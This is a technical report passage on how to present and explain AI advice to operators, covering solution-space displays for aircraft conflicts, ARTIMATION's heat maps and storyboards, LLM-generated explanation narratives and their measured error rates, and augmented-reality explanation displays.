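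The idea comes from ecological interface design, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed in papers published between 1989 and 1992. "Ecological" here refers to the relation between people and the surroundings they act in. The designer first works out what limits any action in the work, whoever takes it, and then makes those limits visible. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution Space Path Planning*, divide the limits into causal ones, such as physics, and intentional ones, such as procedures. For example, an airliner's inability to turn on the spot is a causal limit, while the rule that keeps aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart is an intentional one.

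Suppose a plant operator has separate gauges for the cooling water's pressure and temperature. The danger is boiling, which depends on both, so the operator has to combine the readings from memory. An ecological display might plot pressure against temperature and draw the boiling curve. The operator can then see how far the water is from boiling and which changes would bring it closer.

This approach suits automated advice because the limits are the same whether a person, a list of rules or a neural network chose the action. A designer can therefore plot a system's proposal on such a display without knowing how the system produced it.

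### The geometry of two crossing aircraft

The two converging aircraft from the start of the report can serve as an example. One, which the controller is about to turn, is flying north. The other is flying west at the same altitude. Each is 40 nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross and covers 8 nautical miles a minute, so without a turn they would meet there in five minutes.

Let Δp be the position of the northbound aircraft relative to the other, and Δv its relative velocity. The standard formulas, which Zou and colleagues also use, give the time until the two are closest and the distance between them at that time:

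$$t = -\frac{\Delta v \cdot \Delta p}{\|\Delta v\|^2} \qquad\qquad d = \frac{\|\Delta v \times \Delta p\|}{\|\Delta v\|}$$

If t is zero or negative, the aircraft are already at their closest, and d is simply their present distance.

With the crossing point as origin, east as the first coordinate and north as the second, the northbound aircraft is at (0, −40) and the westbound one at (40, 0). Δp is therefore (−40, −40). Now the northbound aircraft turns 10 degrees to the right, away from the other's direction of travel and towards the side it is coming from. Its velocity becomes (8 sin 10°, 8 cos 10°), or (1.39, 7.88). The other's is (−8, 0), so Δv is (9.39, 7.88), with a length of 12.26. The cross product has a size of 40 × (9.39 − 7.88) = 60.4, and 60.4 / 12.26 is about 4.9 miles. The same calculation for other turns gives:

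| Turn by the northbound aircraft | Closest approach (miles) | Minutes until then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.0 |
| 10 degrees right | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| 20 degrees right | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| 10 degrees left | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| 20 degrees left | 9.8 | 6.1 |

Because the speeds are equal, the distance formula simplifies to 56.6 × sin(θ/2), where 56.6 miles is the present distance and θ is the turn. A 5-mile minimum requires a turn of at least 10.1 degrees in either direction, so a 10-degree turn falls just short.

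The first bar below shows this result for all turns up to 60 degrees, with # for unsafe and = for safe. The second bar adds a third aircraft, 80 miles north of the first and 15 miles east of its track, flying south at the same speed.

```
60L       40L       20L        0        20R       40R       60R
 |---------|---------|---------|---------|---------|---------|
 =========================###########=========================  two aircraft
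 =========================###########==#######================  three aircraft

^

advice: 20 degrees right
```

Following the tool's advice would keep the northbound aircraft 9.8 miles from the westbound one, but would bring it within a mile of the southbound one about five minutes from now. The southbound aircraft rules out right turns between about 14 and 28 degrees. If the controller issues headings in steps of 5 degrees, they can't use the narrow gap between the two unsafe blocks, and the smallest safe turns are 15 degrees left and 30 degrees right. An attribution chart might have shown a short bar for the southbound aircraft, but the controller would have had to guess whether the tool had failed to account for that aircraft or the aircraft was irrelevant.

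Such a bar doesn't show the size of the margin, since it uses the same symbol for a tenth of a mile as for 30 miles. Its edges also depend on assumptions about speed. An 11-degree right turn clears the westbound aircraft by 5.4 miles, but if that aircraft flies 12 knots slower than expected, the distance falls to 4.8 miles. Zou and colleagues note that controllers usually deal with such uncertainty by adding a buffer to the minimum. A display can do the same.

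Nor does the bar show how the aircraft gets back to its route. Three established displays handle speed, place and route differently:

- The Solution Space Diagram draws the unsafe combinations of heading and speed around the aircraft's velocity arrow.
- The Highly Interactive Problem Solver marks the stretches of a track on which the aircraft would come too close to another.
- The Travel Space Representation marks the places where the controller may put one extra waypoint, so that the aircraft flies around the conflict and then rejoins its route.

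The third of these combines several limits. If the next point on the route is 80 miles ahead and the aircraft may arrive up to five minutes late, it can fly 40 extra miles at 8 miles a minute. The waypoints it can use and still arrive in time lie inside an ellipse, which extends almost 45 miles to either side of the direct line at the halfway point. However, the aircraft would have to turn 96 degrees at a waypoint that far out. If turns are limited to 60 degrees, a halfway waypoint can be at most 23 miles off the direct line. The display then removes every waypoint that would lead to a conflict.

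Zou and colleagues report that studies have found that these displays support controllers effectively, but that the displays do not necessarily make traffic more efficient and their users often miss the best solution. In 2024 the Maastricht control centre, which handles high-altitude traffic, brought a tool called LORD into daily work. It uses the same principle as the Solution Space Diagram.

### How ARTIMATION built its heat map

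ARTIMATION's heat map also showed safe and unsafe regions, but the team derived them from a search instead of a formula. Hurter, Degas and colleagues describe the search, a genetic algorithm, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*. Each candidate was a full set of trajectories for the aircraft involved, some altered and some not. The algorithm scored candidates on how long any conflicts lasted, how long the trajectories were and how many changes of direction they required. It kept some weaker candidates along with the best ones so that the search would not narrow too soon.

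An ordinary tool would show only the winner. The ARTIMATION team also used the other candidates. They smoothed each one with a Gaussian kernel, which turns a thin line into a band that is densest along the middle and fades towards the edges, and added the bands together. In symbols, a density map of this kind is

$$D(x) = \sum_j \int \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - \tau_j(s)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) ds$$

where x is a place on the map, τ_j is the j-th trajectory, s runs along it, and σ sets the width of the band. Trajectories without conflicts produced the green zones and trajectories with conflicts the red ones, on top of the proposed solution.

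In the published example, the map's green zones suggest that one aircraft can continue or turn left and that two others must turn left. The boundary between green and red shows how long the controller can wait before turning each aircraft. The team tested the map with 21 controllers and trainees, who found the proposed solution easier to understand without the map.

A weakness of this construction is that the density shows where the algorithm searched, so a blank area may be safe but unexplored. In the crossing example, suppose the algorithm finds good right turns early and spends the rest of its time refining them. It tries a few small left turns, which conflict, and no larger ones. The map then has a green zone to the right, a red zone straight ahead and nothing to the left of the red zone. A controller would probably take the blank area for forbidden airspace, but the table shows that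 a 20-degree left turn gives the same 9.8 miles as a 20-degree right turn. The same doubt applies to the published example, where the two aircraft "need" to turn left only if the algorithm tested right turns adequately.

A deep green means that many candidates passed through that place, not that the margin there is large. A genetic algorithm produces more and more candidates near those that already score well. Smoothing adds another error where precision matters most, at the boundary between safe and unsafe turns. After 40 miles, the tracks of a 10-degree turn (unsafe) and an 11-degree turn (safe) are only 0.7 miles apart, so a band a mile wide would blend them.

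Adding up the trajectories also loses information about which ones belong together. In the example, the conflict disappears if the northbound aircraft turns 20 degrees right or if the westbound one turns 20 degrees left, so both turns could appear in green. But if the controller orders both, the aircraft collide after 3.9 minutes, because each has turned towards the other's new track.

Designers could fix much of this by testing an evenly spaced set of turns with the closest-approach formula after the search ends, showing anything still untested in a separate colour, and redrawing the map for the second aircraft as soon as the controller chooses a turn for the first. Work on a newer planner suggests that these changes would take little computing time.

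### A planner that searches the display itself

Zou and colleagues built a route-finding algorithm out of solution spaces, whereas the usual approach is to draw a display after an algorithm has found a route. From the aircraft's present position, the algorithm works out every point the aircraft could fly to next, given the permitted delay, a maximum turn of 60 degrees, a minimum of 10 miles between waypoints, any closed airspace and the known routes of other aircraft. It picks the most promising point, works out the next solution space from there, and repeats these steps until the route reaches the exit.

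Their fastest method first calculates conflict zones, the areas where an aircraft would come too close to another if it changed only its heading. It treats each zone as a solid obstacle and then determines which points are "visible" from the aircraft, meaning that no obstacle blocks the straight line to them. The screen shows the ellipse of permitted delay, with reachable cells in green and conflict zones in red, and users can point at a zone to see which aircraft causes it. With this method, a blank cell inside the ellipse means that the algorithm checked it and found it unreachable.

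The researchers tested the planner on random traffic in the Delta sector above the Netherlands, with 2 to 20 aircraft at one altitude and 100 scenarios for each number of aircraft. Aircraft planned their routes one at a time, each avoiding the aircraft whose routes were already planned. With a grid of 5-mile cells and up to five extra waypoints, the faster version of the zone method took 3.69 milliseconds per route on average. Human response times are generally 100 to 200 milliseconds, so a controller could drag a waypoint and see the consequences without noticeable delay.

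However, "unreachable" depends on how the algorithm checks for conflicts. Calculating the exact closest approach for every cell was slower, at 12.53 milliseconds, but found a route for 99.67 per cent of aircraft, compared with 98.52 per cent for conflict zones. A third method, which compares the times at which aircraft occupy each cell, found routes for only 91.58 per cent, falling to about 80 per cent with 20 aircraft. Coarse cells cause false conflicts in that method, so a display based on it would hide some safe options from the controller. The faster version of the planner can also miss a route because it keeps only one way of reaching each point, and arriving on a different heading might have allowed other turns.

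All of these figures come from simulations with constant speeds, no wind and instant turns. The researchers expect the planner to be easy to understand because its pictures come directly from its calculations. This does make the pictures more faithful than a separately derived explanation would be, but the researchers ran no user study, so they haven't shown that controllers can read them.

### A study of people watching an algorithm search

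Zou and Borst, two of the same researchers, had earlier examined how much people learn from such pictures. Their study, *Algorithmic transparency in path planning* (2025), used six levels of display, each adding to the one before. Level 0 shows the finished route. Level 1 adds the limits on where a route may go, and Level 2 adds the grid or sample points that the algorithm uses. Level 3 adds the points it has examined, Level 4 the branching tree of partial routes, and Level 5 a replay of the whole search. Only Level 1 resembles a solution-space display; the higher levels show how the algorithm works.

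The 40 participants were staff and students at Delft University of Technology who had no detailed knowledge of pathfinding. None took part as a controller. Half saw Theta*, which searches a grid, and half saw Informed RRT*, which grows a tree of routes towards randomly chosen points. Everyone worked from Level 1 to Level 5, adding and removing obstacles to see how the route changed. At each level they answered the same eight questions about the algorithm and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They had up to an hour.

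| | Theta*, Level 1 | Theta*, Level 5 | Informed RRT*, Level 1 | Informed RRT*, Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 32% | 54% | 47% | 63% |
| Average confidence | 58.5 | 75.2 | 57.3 | 72.8 |

Two questions were true-or-false and the other six had one right answer among four, so guessing would score about 31 per cent on average. The Theta* group began at roughly that level. The rise in accuracy from Level 1 to Level 5 was statistically significant for both algorithms, but part of it may be due to practice, because everyone saw the levels in the same order and no group stayed at Level 1 for comparison. Confidence rose more consistently than accuracy, and it rose for both wrong and right answers.

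Participants did better with Informed RRT* than with Theta*, although the researchers had expected the orderly Theta* to be easier to understand. The random points may have shown participants how Informed RRT* explores, whereas some participants thought the neat routes of Theta* came from following the corners of obstacles.

One result relevant to solution-space displays comes from a question about what limited the route. The answer was its maximum length, which the display drew as an ellipse from Level 1 onwards, but participants found the question hard and experimented for a long time to find the answer. Zou and Borst suggest writing the current and maximum length beside the drawing. A newcomer needs to know what kind of limit a boundary represents as well as where it lies. The display also drew single points as square cells, which led to wrong answers on another question. Some people who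 had answered correctly changed to a wrong answer at Levels 4 and 5, after seeing more information.

Showing a search also takes computing time. On one set of maps from a computer game, extracting the full tree at every step added, on average, 69 times the original running time of A*, a classic route-finding algorithm. Recording only the new branches during the search added 20 per cent, but rebuilding all the trees afterwards took about 30 times the original running time. That delay is acceptable for a training replay, but not for a controller who is dealing with a conflict.

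### Mallard's plan inspector and conflict history

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, a rule-based program for controlling traffic on fixed, satellite-guided lanes. Mallard has separate displays for these two situations. To handle a predicted conflict, it classifies the conflict by the two aircraft's headings, speeds and vertical movements, then looks up a ranked list of remedies, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes or sending one of them lower. It inserts the first remedy into the plans and simulates the whole sector up to an hour ahead, with variations in wind, slow pilot responses and loss of radio contact. If a new conflict appears, it tries to resolve that one too, or goes back and tries the next remedy.

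For training and review, the plan inspector shows the chain of instructions for one aircraft. Each link contains an instruction, the condition that triggers it and the condition that shows it is complete. The instruction to resume the normal route might have the trigger "lateral separation above 5 miles" instead of a clock time, so it remains valid if wind delays the aircraft. A conflict history links each predicted conflict to its class, the chosen remedy and the resulting change of plan, and the user can replay it step by step. In one published screen, an aircraft is due to descend through another's altitude in about 13 minutes, and the controller can drag a slider along the timeline to check whether the danger is real.

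During live work, controllers would see much less: the intended tracks, the points where the next instructions are due, the instructions ready to issue, and conflict alerts with suggested solutions. They could call up the reasoning.

Kent and colleagues took working controllers and instructors through Mallard's logic, who said it broadly matched their own reasoning. Prototypes of both kinds of display exist, but the team has not yet evaluated them with controllers. The history is also limited because Mallard accepts the first complete plan that passes its simulation. Users would need to learn that the answer to "why not climb instead?" will often be that Mallard never tried a climb.

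### Justifying advice without revealing its origin

A critic could object that a solution-space display justifies advice without explaining it. In the example with two aircraft, a neural network might propose turning 20 degrees right because of a quirk in its training data. The display would still place the proposal in the safe region, and the controller would learn nothing about the quirk. By this report's definitions, the display is evidence about the model's advice rather than an explanation of the model.

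The usual defence of these displays is that they give operators exactly the evidence they need. A controller with less than a minute has to decide whether a turn is safe, and the closest-approach formula shows this regardless of how the network arrived at its proposal. Zou and Borst started from the opposite assumption, that understanding an algorithm's process should naturally lead to understanding its result. Their figures make this approach unpromising in live traffic, because even the better group answered only 63 per cent of the questions correctly after working through every level. In his dissertation, *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, Zou accepts that time pressure and workload may limit the usefulness of transparency in operations, and adds that operators may need less of it as they gain expertise or trust.

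The reply is convincing when the controller is deciding whether to accept or reject a single turn, but weaker when several actions are safe. If the tool proposes 20 degrees right and the controller prefers 20 degrees left, the display shows both as safe and gives no reason for the tool's choice. The tool may be using information about a closed area that the display leaves out, or it may be biased toward right turns. Controllers who want to predict the tool's errors, and engineers who have to correct them, need to know which explanation is right.

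The display can also be wrong in the same way as the tool. If both take an aircraft's altitude from the same faulty report, both will present a dangerous turn as safe, and their agreement will look to the controller like confirmation from two sources. Showing more of the tool's reasoning would not reveal the fault. A display that takes its positions and predictions from a separate source, where one exists, would let the controller check the tool.

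## Explanations told as a sequence of events

Data-driven storytelling can explain why a tool proposed one safe turn over another, which a solution-space display does not show. A short series of annotated views can show the traffic after the proposed turn and then after an alternative, with a note on why the tool ranked it lower.

### Stories, dashboards and animations

In 2010 Edward Segel and Jeffrey Heer examined 58 examples of what they called narrative visualisation. About 70 per cent came from journalism, according to slides from a University of Washington course. Teaching slides from Georgia Tech (2016) list the features that Segel and Heer compared. The visual features include layout, highlighting and cues that guide viewers between views. The structural features are the order of the views, the amount of interaction, and the messages (captions, annotations) that point out what to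 notice.

An author-driven story has a fixed order, many messages and little interaction. A reader-driven display has few messages and lets viewers explore in their own order. Many examples mix the two, such as the "martini glass", which starts with a fixed sequence (the stem) and then lets viewers explore freely.

A dashboard is close to the reader-driven extreme because it shows several views at once and viewers decide where to look first. An animation has a fixed order but not necessarily a message. For example, a replay of radar traffic shows everything that moved and leaves viewers to work out what mattered. It becomes a story when someone selects the important moments and comments on each. A story can also depart from chronological order, going back to the moment of decision to show what another choice would have led to.

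### ARTIMATION's storyboard

ARTIMATION's storyboard for controllers does this. Hurter and colleagues cite *Data-Driven Storytelling*, a 2018 book by Riche, Hurter, Diakopoulos and Carpendale, for its two techniques, step-based explanation and counterfactual explanation. The storyboard has three parts:

- a timeline of three images, showing the steps that resolve the conflict
- an alternative solution, which also works but is less efficient
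- a "limit solution", for a controller who does not act right away

The project's plainest display, the "black box", already drew the proposed routes on the map, numbered the orders and marked the smallest distance between aircraft. The timeline adds only the position of the traffic at each step. Unlike the heat map, it also keeps related moves together, because each storyboard solution is a complete set.

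Comparing the chosen solution with the alternative gives a reason for the choice, because the genetic algorithm scored both by the same rule. But "less efficient" means less efficient by that rule. Experienced controllers told the researchers that they sometimes spread changes over several flights so that no single flight suffers too much, a strategy the algorithm did not account for. They could reasonably prefer the solution the storyboard ranks lower.

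Hurter and colleagues describe the limit solution in two ways. Their text presents it as what the controller must do if the proposal is not carried out at once. Their caption describes a good solution that comes close to the minimum separation. The two aircraft from the earlier example, 40 miles from their crossing point and flying at 8 miles a minute, show how these descriptions are related. If the northbound aircraft turns by an angle θ after w minutes, the closest approach in miles is

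$$d = 56.6\left(1 - \frac{w}{5}\right)\sin\frac{\theta}{2}$$

| Minutes before the turn | Closest approach, 20 degrees right | Closest approach, 30 degrees right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 miles | 14.6 miles |
| 1 | 7.9 miles | 11.7 miles |
| 2 | 5.9 miles | 8.8 miles |
| 2.5 | 4.9 miles | 7.3 miles |
| 3 | 3.9 miles | 5.9 miles |

The 20-degree turn stays above the 5-mile minimum for about 2 minutes and 27 seconds. A panel drawn for that moment would fit the caption, while one showing a 30-degree turn at three minutes would fit the text, since the original proposal no longer works by then. A controller needs to know which one is shown, so the panel should state both the turn and the deadline.

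The deadline also needs a margin because the formula assumes that the aircraft turns instantly. If the instruction, the pilot's reply and the turn take 30 seconds, the controller has to start speaking within two minutes.

### Which panels are counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation describes how a result would have differed if something had been different. The alternative, which changes the action, and the limit solution, which changes its timing, are both counterfactual. The timeline forecasts what will happen if the controller follows the advice.

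In machine-learning research, "counterfactual" usually has a narrower meaning, which is a change to the model's input that would have changed its output. The earlier delay model predicts 40 minutes when there is a storm and the inbound aircraft is late. Suppose it issues a warning for any predicted delay above 30 minutes. It would predict 16 minutes if the inbound aircraft were on time, or 22 minutes if the weather were clear, and would give no warning in either case. Both counterfactuals are correct, so a designer who shows only one in effect chooses whether the operator blames the late aircraft or the storm.

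ARTIMATION's panels show what would happen to the aircraft after a different action, but not which change in the traffic would have led the algorithm to propose something else.

### Narratives written by language models

ARTIMATION's team designed its storyboard for one task, but language models can now write an explanation for each new prediction. David Martens and colleagues introduced this approach in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023). Most such systems begin with a table of SHAP attributions. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) gives the language model each input's name, description, value, average value and attribution, sorted by importance. It then asks for at most ten sentences covering the prediction and its four most important inputs.

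In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had a language model read images of explanation charts and write a text to go beside each one. The reader gets an illustrated explanation, although the language model might misread the chart.

*How good is my story?* (2024) introduced a method for checking narratives against the SHAP table. A separate language model extracts the narrative's claims about each input. Comparing these claims with the table shows whether the narrative gives the correct direction (whether the input raised or lowered the prediction), order of importance and input value.

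Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used this method on five language models, which explained 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education. Subtracting their accuracy figures from 100 gives these error rates:

| Language model | Wrong direction | Wrong order | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.4% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
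| GPT-4.1 | 5.6% | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| Mistral Large | 10.3% | 19.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 23.8% | 27.2% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.8% | 27.5% | 4.5% |

Errors in the direction of an input's effect are probably the most dangerous for an operator, who may try to correct something that was helping. The percentages apply to single inputs, so they understate how often a whole narrative contains an error. If errors were independent, a narrative about three inputs would contain at least one wrong direction about 4 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 64 per cent of the time with GPT-4o mini.

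The errors followed a pattern. In 86 per cent of the cases where a narrative got an input's direction wrong, it presented a favourable input as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this kind of error a "plausible falsehood". When all three main inputs pointed towards a student passing, two of the models produced narratives that wrongly said students who had never failed a class had faced challenges in the past. An air traffic version might present an ample height difference between aircraft as a reason for a conflict alert. This would sound right because people expect the reasons for an alert to be signs of danger.

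He and Martens tried to remove such errors automatically. They started with 100 narratives from the worst of four runs and found errors in 31. In their best system, a checker flagged the wrong claims and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote them, leaving 3 faulty narratives. Adding another language model to make the text flow better lowered ranking accuracy on four of the five datasets. Designers who want smooth prose should therefore run the factual check last.

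None of these checks covers everything in a narrative. Language models often add a mechanism, such as "the storm slowed the turnaround", and *How good is my story?* notes that nobody can check such additions against SHAP. The checks also rely on the SHAP table being correct, so a narrative can pass them and still misrepresent the model.

### How readers rate the narratives

Readers like these texts much more than their error rates justify. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that general users in work by Martens and colleagues found narratives more convincing than the original explanations in 93 per cent of cases for SHAP and 90 per cent for counterfactuals. In an experiment by Truss and colleagues, 128 people rated their understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale when a chart came with generated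 text, and their trust 0.26 points higher. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a clinical system, reports a score of 0.807 for its narratives on "human-aligned" criteria, against 0.558 for SHAP output alone. The factors its narratives mentioned accounted for 94 per cent of the total attribution, but this figure does not measure whether the narratives described those factors' effects correctly.

Convincing text does not necessarily improve decisions. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict incomes or exam results with a language model's help. Narratives did not make them more accurate, but a neutrally worded one made them follow the model's prediction more often, including when it was wrong. The narratives were the model's justifications of its own predictions, written without any attributions.

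Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested narratives based on SHAP in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using language models in place of human readers. The models estimated how far off a forecast of household electricity use was. Their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right narrative and 3.90 with one written for a different forecast. Their accuracy hardly changed.

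In another test, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the inputs to make the forecasts unreliable. The language models flagged 30 per cent of the bad forecasts without narratives but only 15 per cent with them. The narratives described the attributions faithfully, but the attributions came from corrupted data. A failed sensor in a plant could have the same effect. The researchers suggest showing a separate warning before the narrative when inputs look unlike the training data. People may react differently from language models, but the suggestion is sensible either way.

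### Whether a sequence helps the operator

One argument for stories is that people remember sequences. Slides from the University of Washington cite Gershon and Page (2001) for the view that stories are easier to understand than lists, but that doesn't show they are easier to remember. Even if operators remember stories better, this would help mainly in debriefing, since a controller with less than a minute to act doesn't need to remember an explanation for long.

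A better argument for explaining decisions as a sequence is that some control orders have to come before others, and a safe option may be available only for a limited time. The limit solution includes information that a static map of the current situation leaves out, and this may be the storyboard's most useful contribution.

A sequence directs attention, as proponents also say, but a controller following the story has less attention for the rest of the sector. Controllers in the ARTIMATION trial warned that the time needed to take in the storyboard could lead to cognitive tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on one thing and misses others.

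The choice of alternative can also make a storyboard misleading, because there is room for only one of the many that the algorithm tried. In the example with two aircraft, turning 20 degrees left gives the same separation as the proposed 20 degrees right. If a designer or an automatic rule showed 40 degrees left instead, the proposal would look clearly better, even though every panel would be accurate. It would help to state how the system chose the alternative, or to require that it always show the next-best candidate.

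Reading also takes time. Van den Bulck and colleagues allowed up to 250 words for their narratives, which most adults read in about a minute. If the controller spends 30 seconds on a storyboard, the closest approach after a 20-degree turn shrinks from 9.8 miles to 8.8. That is acceptable once, but less so when the controller has three other conflicts to resolve. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, conclude that controllers under time pressure generally prefer any workable solution to studying layers of information, and that the resulting separation would then be enough explanation.

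### One incident in two orders

The most serious objection is that a sequence can suggest causes that the model never represented. Suppose an inbound aircraft falls behind schedule at 13:10 and a storm reaches the airport at 13:50. At 14:00 the delay model reads both facts and predicts that the next departure will be 40 minutes late. A narrative could follow the clock:

> The inbound aircraft fell behind, which raised the expected delay from 10 minutes to 22. Then a storm arrived and pushed it to 40.

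It could also begin with the weather:

> A storm over the airport raised the expected delay from 10 minutes to 16. The inbound aircraft was also late, and that pushed it to 40.

The numbers in both versions are correct, but the storm seems to account for 18 of the 30 added minutes in the clock-order version and only 6 in the weather-first version. They differ because each version includes the entire effect of the interaction between the two inputs in the minutes for the input it mentions last. The Shapley values (12 minutes for the storm and 18 for the late aircraft) average over both orders, but a story can present the inputs in only one order.

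Telling the events in chronological order does not solve the problem, because the model processed both inputs at once. Its prediction would be the same if the storm had come first. The figure of 22 minutes is the answer to a hypothetical question, but the narrative makes it sound like an intermediate step in the prediction.

The automatic check might not help either, because He and Martens usually infer an input's rank from the order in which the narrative mentions it. The late aircraft has the larger Shapley value, so their check would probably pass the clock-order version, which mentions the aircraft first, even though that version's numbers make the storm look more important. It would probably flag the weather-first version, even though its numbers put the late aircraft first, as the Shapley values do.

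Both versions direct attention and would be easy to remember. These are supposed to be strengths of stories, but here they would help a supervisor remember the wrong lesson. A better display would put the predictions side by side: 40 minutes with both problems, 16 without the late aircraft, and 22 without the storm. It needs no sequence and takes a few seconds to read.

This objection applies less to the storyboard for the converging aircraft, because its timeline shows physical events. One aircraft turns and then passes behind the other, and telling those steps in reverse would make no sense. Designers can still choose where to put the deadline. If it comes after the timeline and the alternative, a controller interrupted by a radio call halfway through will know what to do but not how soon. Putting the deadline in the first panel makes that interruption less dangerous.

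## Virtual, augmented and mixed reality displays

Immersive analytics, unlike a storyboard, lets viewers look around the data in any order, usually with a headset. Virtual reality replaces everything the wearer sees. Augmented reality adds graphics to a view of the real surroundings. Mixed reality is a looser term. It often means augmented reality whose graphics stay fixed relative to real objects, so that a virtual model on a table stays there when the wearer walks past.

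*Immersive Analytics* (Dwyer, Riche and colleagues, 2016) reports that close to 40 researchers and practitioners met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to define the field. *Is It My Turn?* (Benk, Weibel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the field's supporters hope spatial surroundings will help people understand abstract data and keep them engaged. Three mechanisms might produce these benefits: seeing depth with both eyes, moving the body to change the view, and placing information on the object it concerns. A display can use any one of them without the others, and their drawbacks differ.

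### Depth, movement and placement

A headset shows each eye a slightly different picture, and the wearer's brain turns the differences into depth. For two points straight ahead, at distances z₁ and z₂, the difference between the eyes' views is approximately the angle

$$\delta \approx b\left(\frac{1}{z_1} - \frac{1}{z_2}\right)$$

where b is the distance between the eyes, about 6.3 centimetres. Points at 1 metre and 1.05 metres differ by 0.17 degrees, which is easy to see. Two aircraft 1,000 and 1,100 metres from a control tower differ by 0.0003 degrees, which nobody can see. Stereoscopic depth can therefore help with a miniature within arm's reach, but not with judging distances through a tower window.

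The earlier delay model could be shown as a miniature surface whose height is the predicted delay, with the weather along one side and the lateness of the inbound aircraft along the other. Its corners would be 10, 16, 22 and 40 minutes high. Without an interaction, the surface would be flat and its highest corner would be at 28 minutes, so the interaction appears as a corner bent upwards by 12 minutes. A table of the four numbers also shows the interaction, whereas a bar chart hides it. A model with 20 inputs would need 190 such surfaces, one for each pair.

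Airspace is hard to show in miniature because it is so thin relative to its width. In a model one metre wide that represents 80 nautical miles, the 5-mile horizontal separation minimum is 6 centimetres long and the usual vertical minimum of 1,000 feet is 2 millimetres high. Making the two look equally large requires stretching the vertical scale about 30 times, and an aircraft climbing at 3 degrees then seems to climb at 58. Near objects also hide far ones. Headsets can strain the eyes because the eyes turn inwards to look at near points while the lenses keep the focus at a single distance.

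Moving one's head or walking around brings hidden points into view. It also helps with judging depth, since near points shift more than far ones. When a model judges camera pictures, moving also changes the model's input, which is probably more valuable. A technician who steps to the left gives the model a new picture and can see whether it still recognises the part. A heatmap on a recorded picture doesn't allow that experiment. However, moving around takes time, floor space and effort, and a controller can't leave the radio and the radar screen to do it. Benk and colleagues also mention headache, nausea, motion sickness and fatigue as possible effects.

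Placing information directly on an object saves the operator from having to match a diagram to the equipment. If a diagram shows one valve in red, a plant operator has to find that valve among 40 similar ones, whereas an augmented reality display marks the valve itself. However, the mark may cover the leak the operator should be looking at, and it draws attention away from unmarked valves. Many explanations also concern things that are not visible. In the earlier example, the northbound aircraft is turned because it would otherwise meet another aircraft five minutes later, in airspace that is still empty when the explanation is shown.

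Fetching and adjusting a headset could take longer than the controller has to decide. Wearing it throughout the shift would avoid the delay, but the controller would have to carry its weight the whole time.

### A shared scatterplot of loan decisions

Benk and colleagues tested depth and movement without placing graphics on a physical object, since a loan application has none. Nine pairs wore HoloLens 2 augmented-reality headsets. In each pair, an industry professional played a bank's risk officer and a student played a machine-learning engineer. Above a standing-height table, they saw a three-dimensional scatterplot in which each sphere represented a customer and its colour showed the model's decision. They could choose which input ran along each axis. To get a counterfactual, they moved a customer's sphere along an axis, for instance to a different age, and saw the model's decision for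 the new value.

The pairs examined a model that turned down older customers, trained a replacement, and checked its errors. They then trained a neural network and used counterfactuals to examine it. All nine pairs found the pattern in the first model when they answered together. The later questions, which participants answered alone, were harder. Only four of the nine professionals and six of the nine students identified the purpose of a counterfactual explanation.

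Participants were more confident than their answers justified. On a scale from 1 to 7, the professionals rated their confidence in counterfactuals as an explanation of the whole model at 5.2 and the students at 4.7, although a counterfactual is valid only for the customer it describes. Benk and colleagues warn that interactive displays can mislead even people who know machine learning, and note that earlier work found the same on ordinary screens. No group in their study used an ordinary screen, so the results can't show whether the headset reduced or increased the overconfidence.

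Working in the headset also caused difficulties. The average usability score was 59.8 out of 100. Three of the nine students liked the hand gestures for selecting things, and one participant's arm was too tired to "click" by the last task. Partners stopped about nine times per session to check that they were seeing the same thing, even though the researchers had told them their displays were synchronised. Both partners could manipulate the scatterplot at once, but they did so only about 10 per cent of the time. They spent almost half the time watching and discussing it. This way of working would suit an instructor and a trainee reviewing an exercise better than a controller resolving a conflict.

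### Heatmaps on real objects

A situated explanation appears on the physical object or scene that the model is judging. Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Eyes of AI*, describe a working system for this. They require the explanation to line up in space with the model's input and to appear while the model is running. Their system uses a Meta Quest 3 headset and works as follows:

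1. The headset's camera sends live pictures to a desktop computer.
2. A network there looks for objects of known classes, such as cans of beans.
3. An attribution method called LayerCAM computes a heatmap for one class that the user has chosen.
4. The headset projects each highlighted point outwards from the camera until it meets a surface in its depth map of the room.
5. The wearer sees red points on that surface. They fade after a few seconds, but the system saves them.

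LayerCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM, which gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients. LayerCAM gives every cell its own weight, which is the cell's gradient if that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$L^c_{u,v} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{u,v}}\Bigr) A^k_{u,v}\Bigr)$$

Suppose a feature map responds to round shapes and has the value 4 in two cells, one over a can of beans and one over a can of salt. The gradients for "beans" are 0.6 and −0.2 respectively. If these are the map's only cells, Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a weight of 0.2, so both cans get 0.8. With LayerCAM, the beans get 2.4 and the salt gets 0. This separation is useful in a room full of similar objects, but LayerCAM still removes evidence against the class, and the system uses late layers, which have coarse grids.

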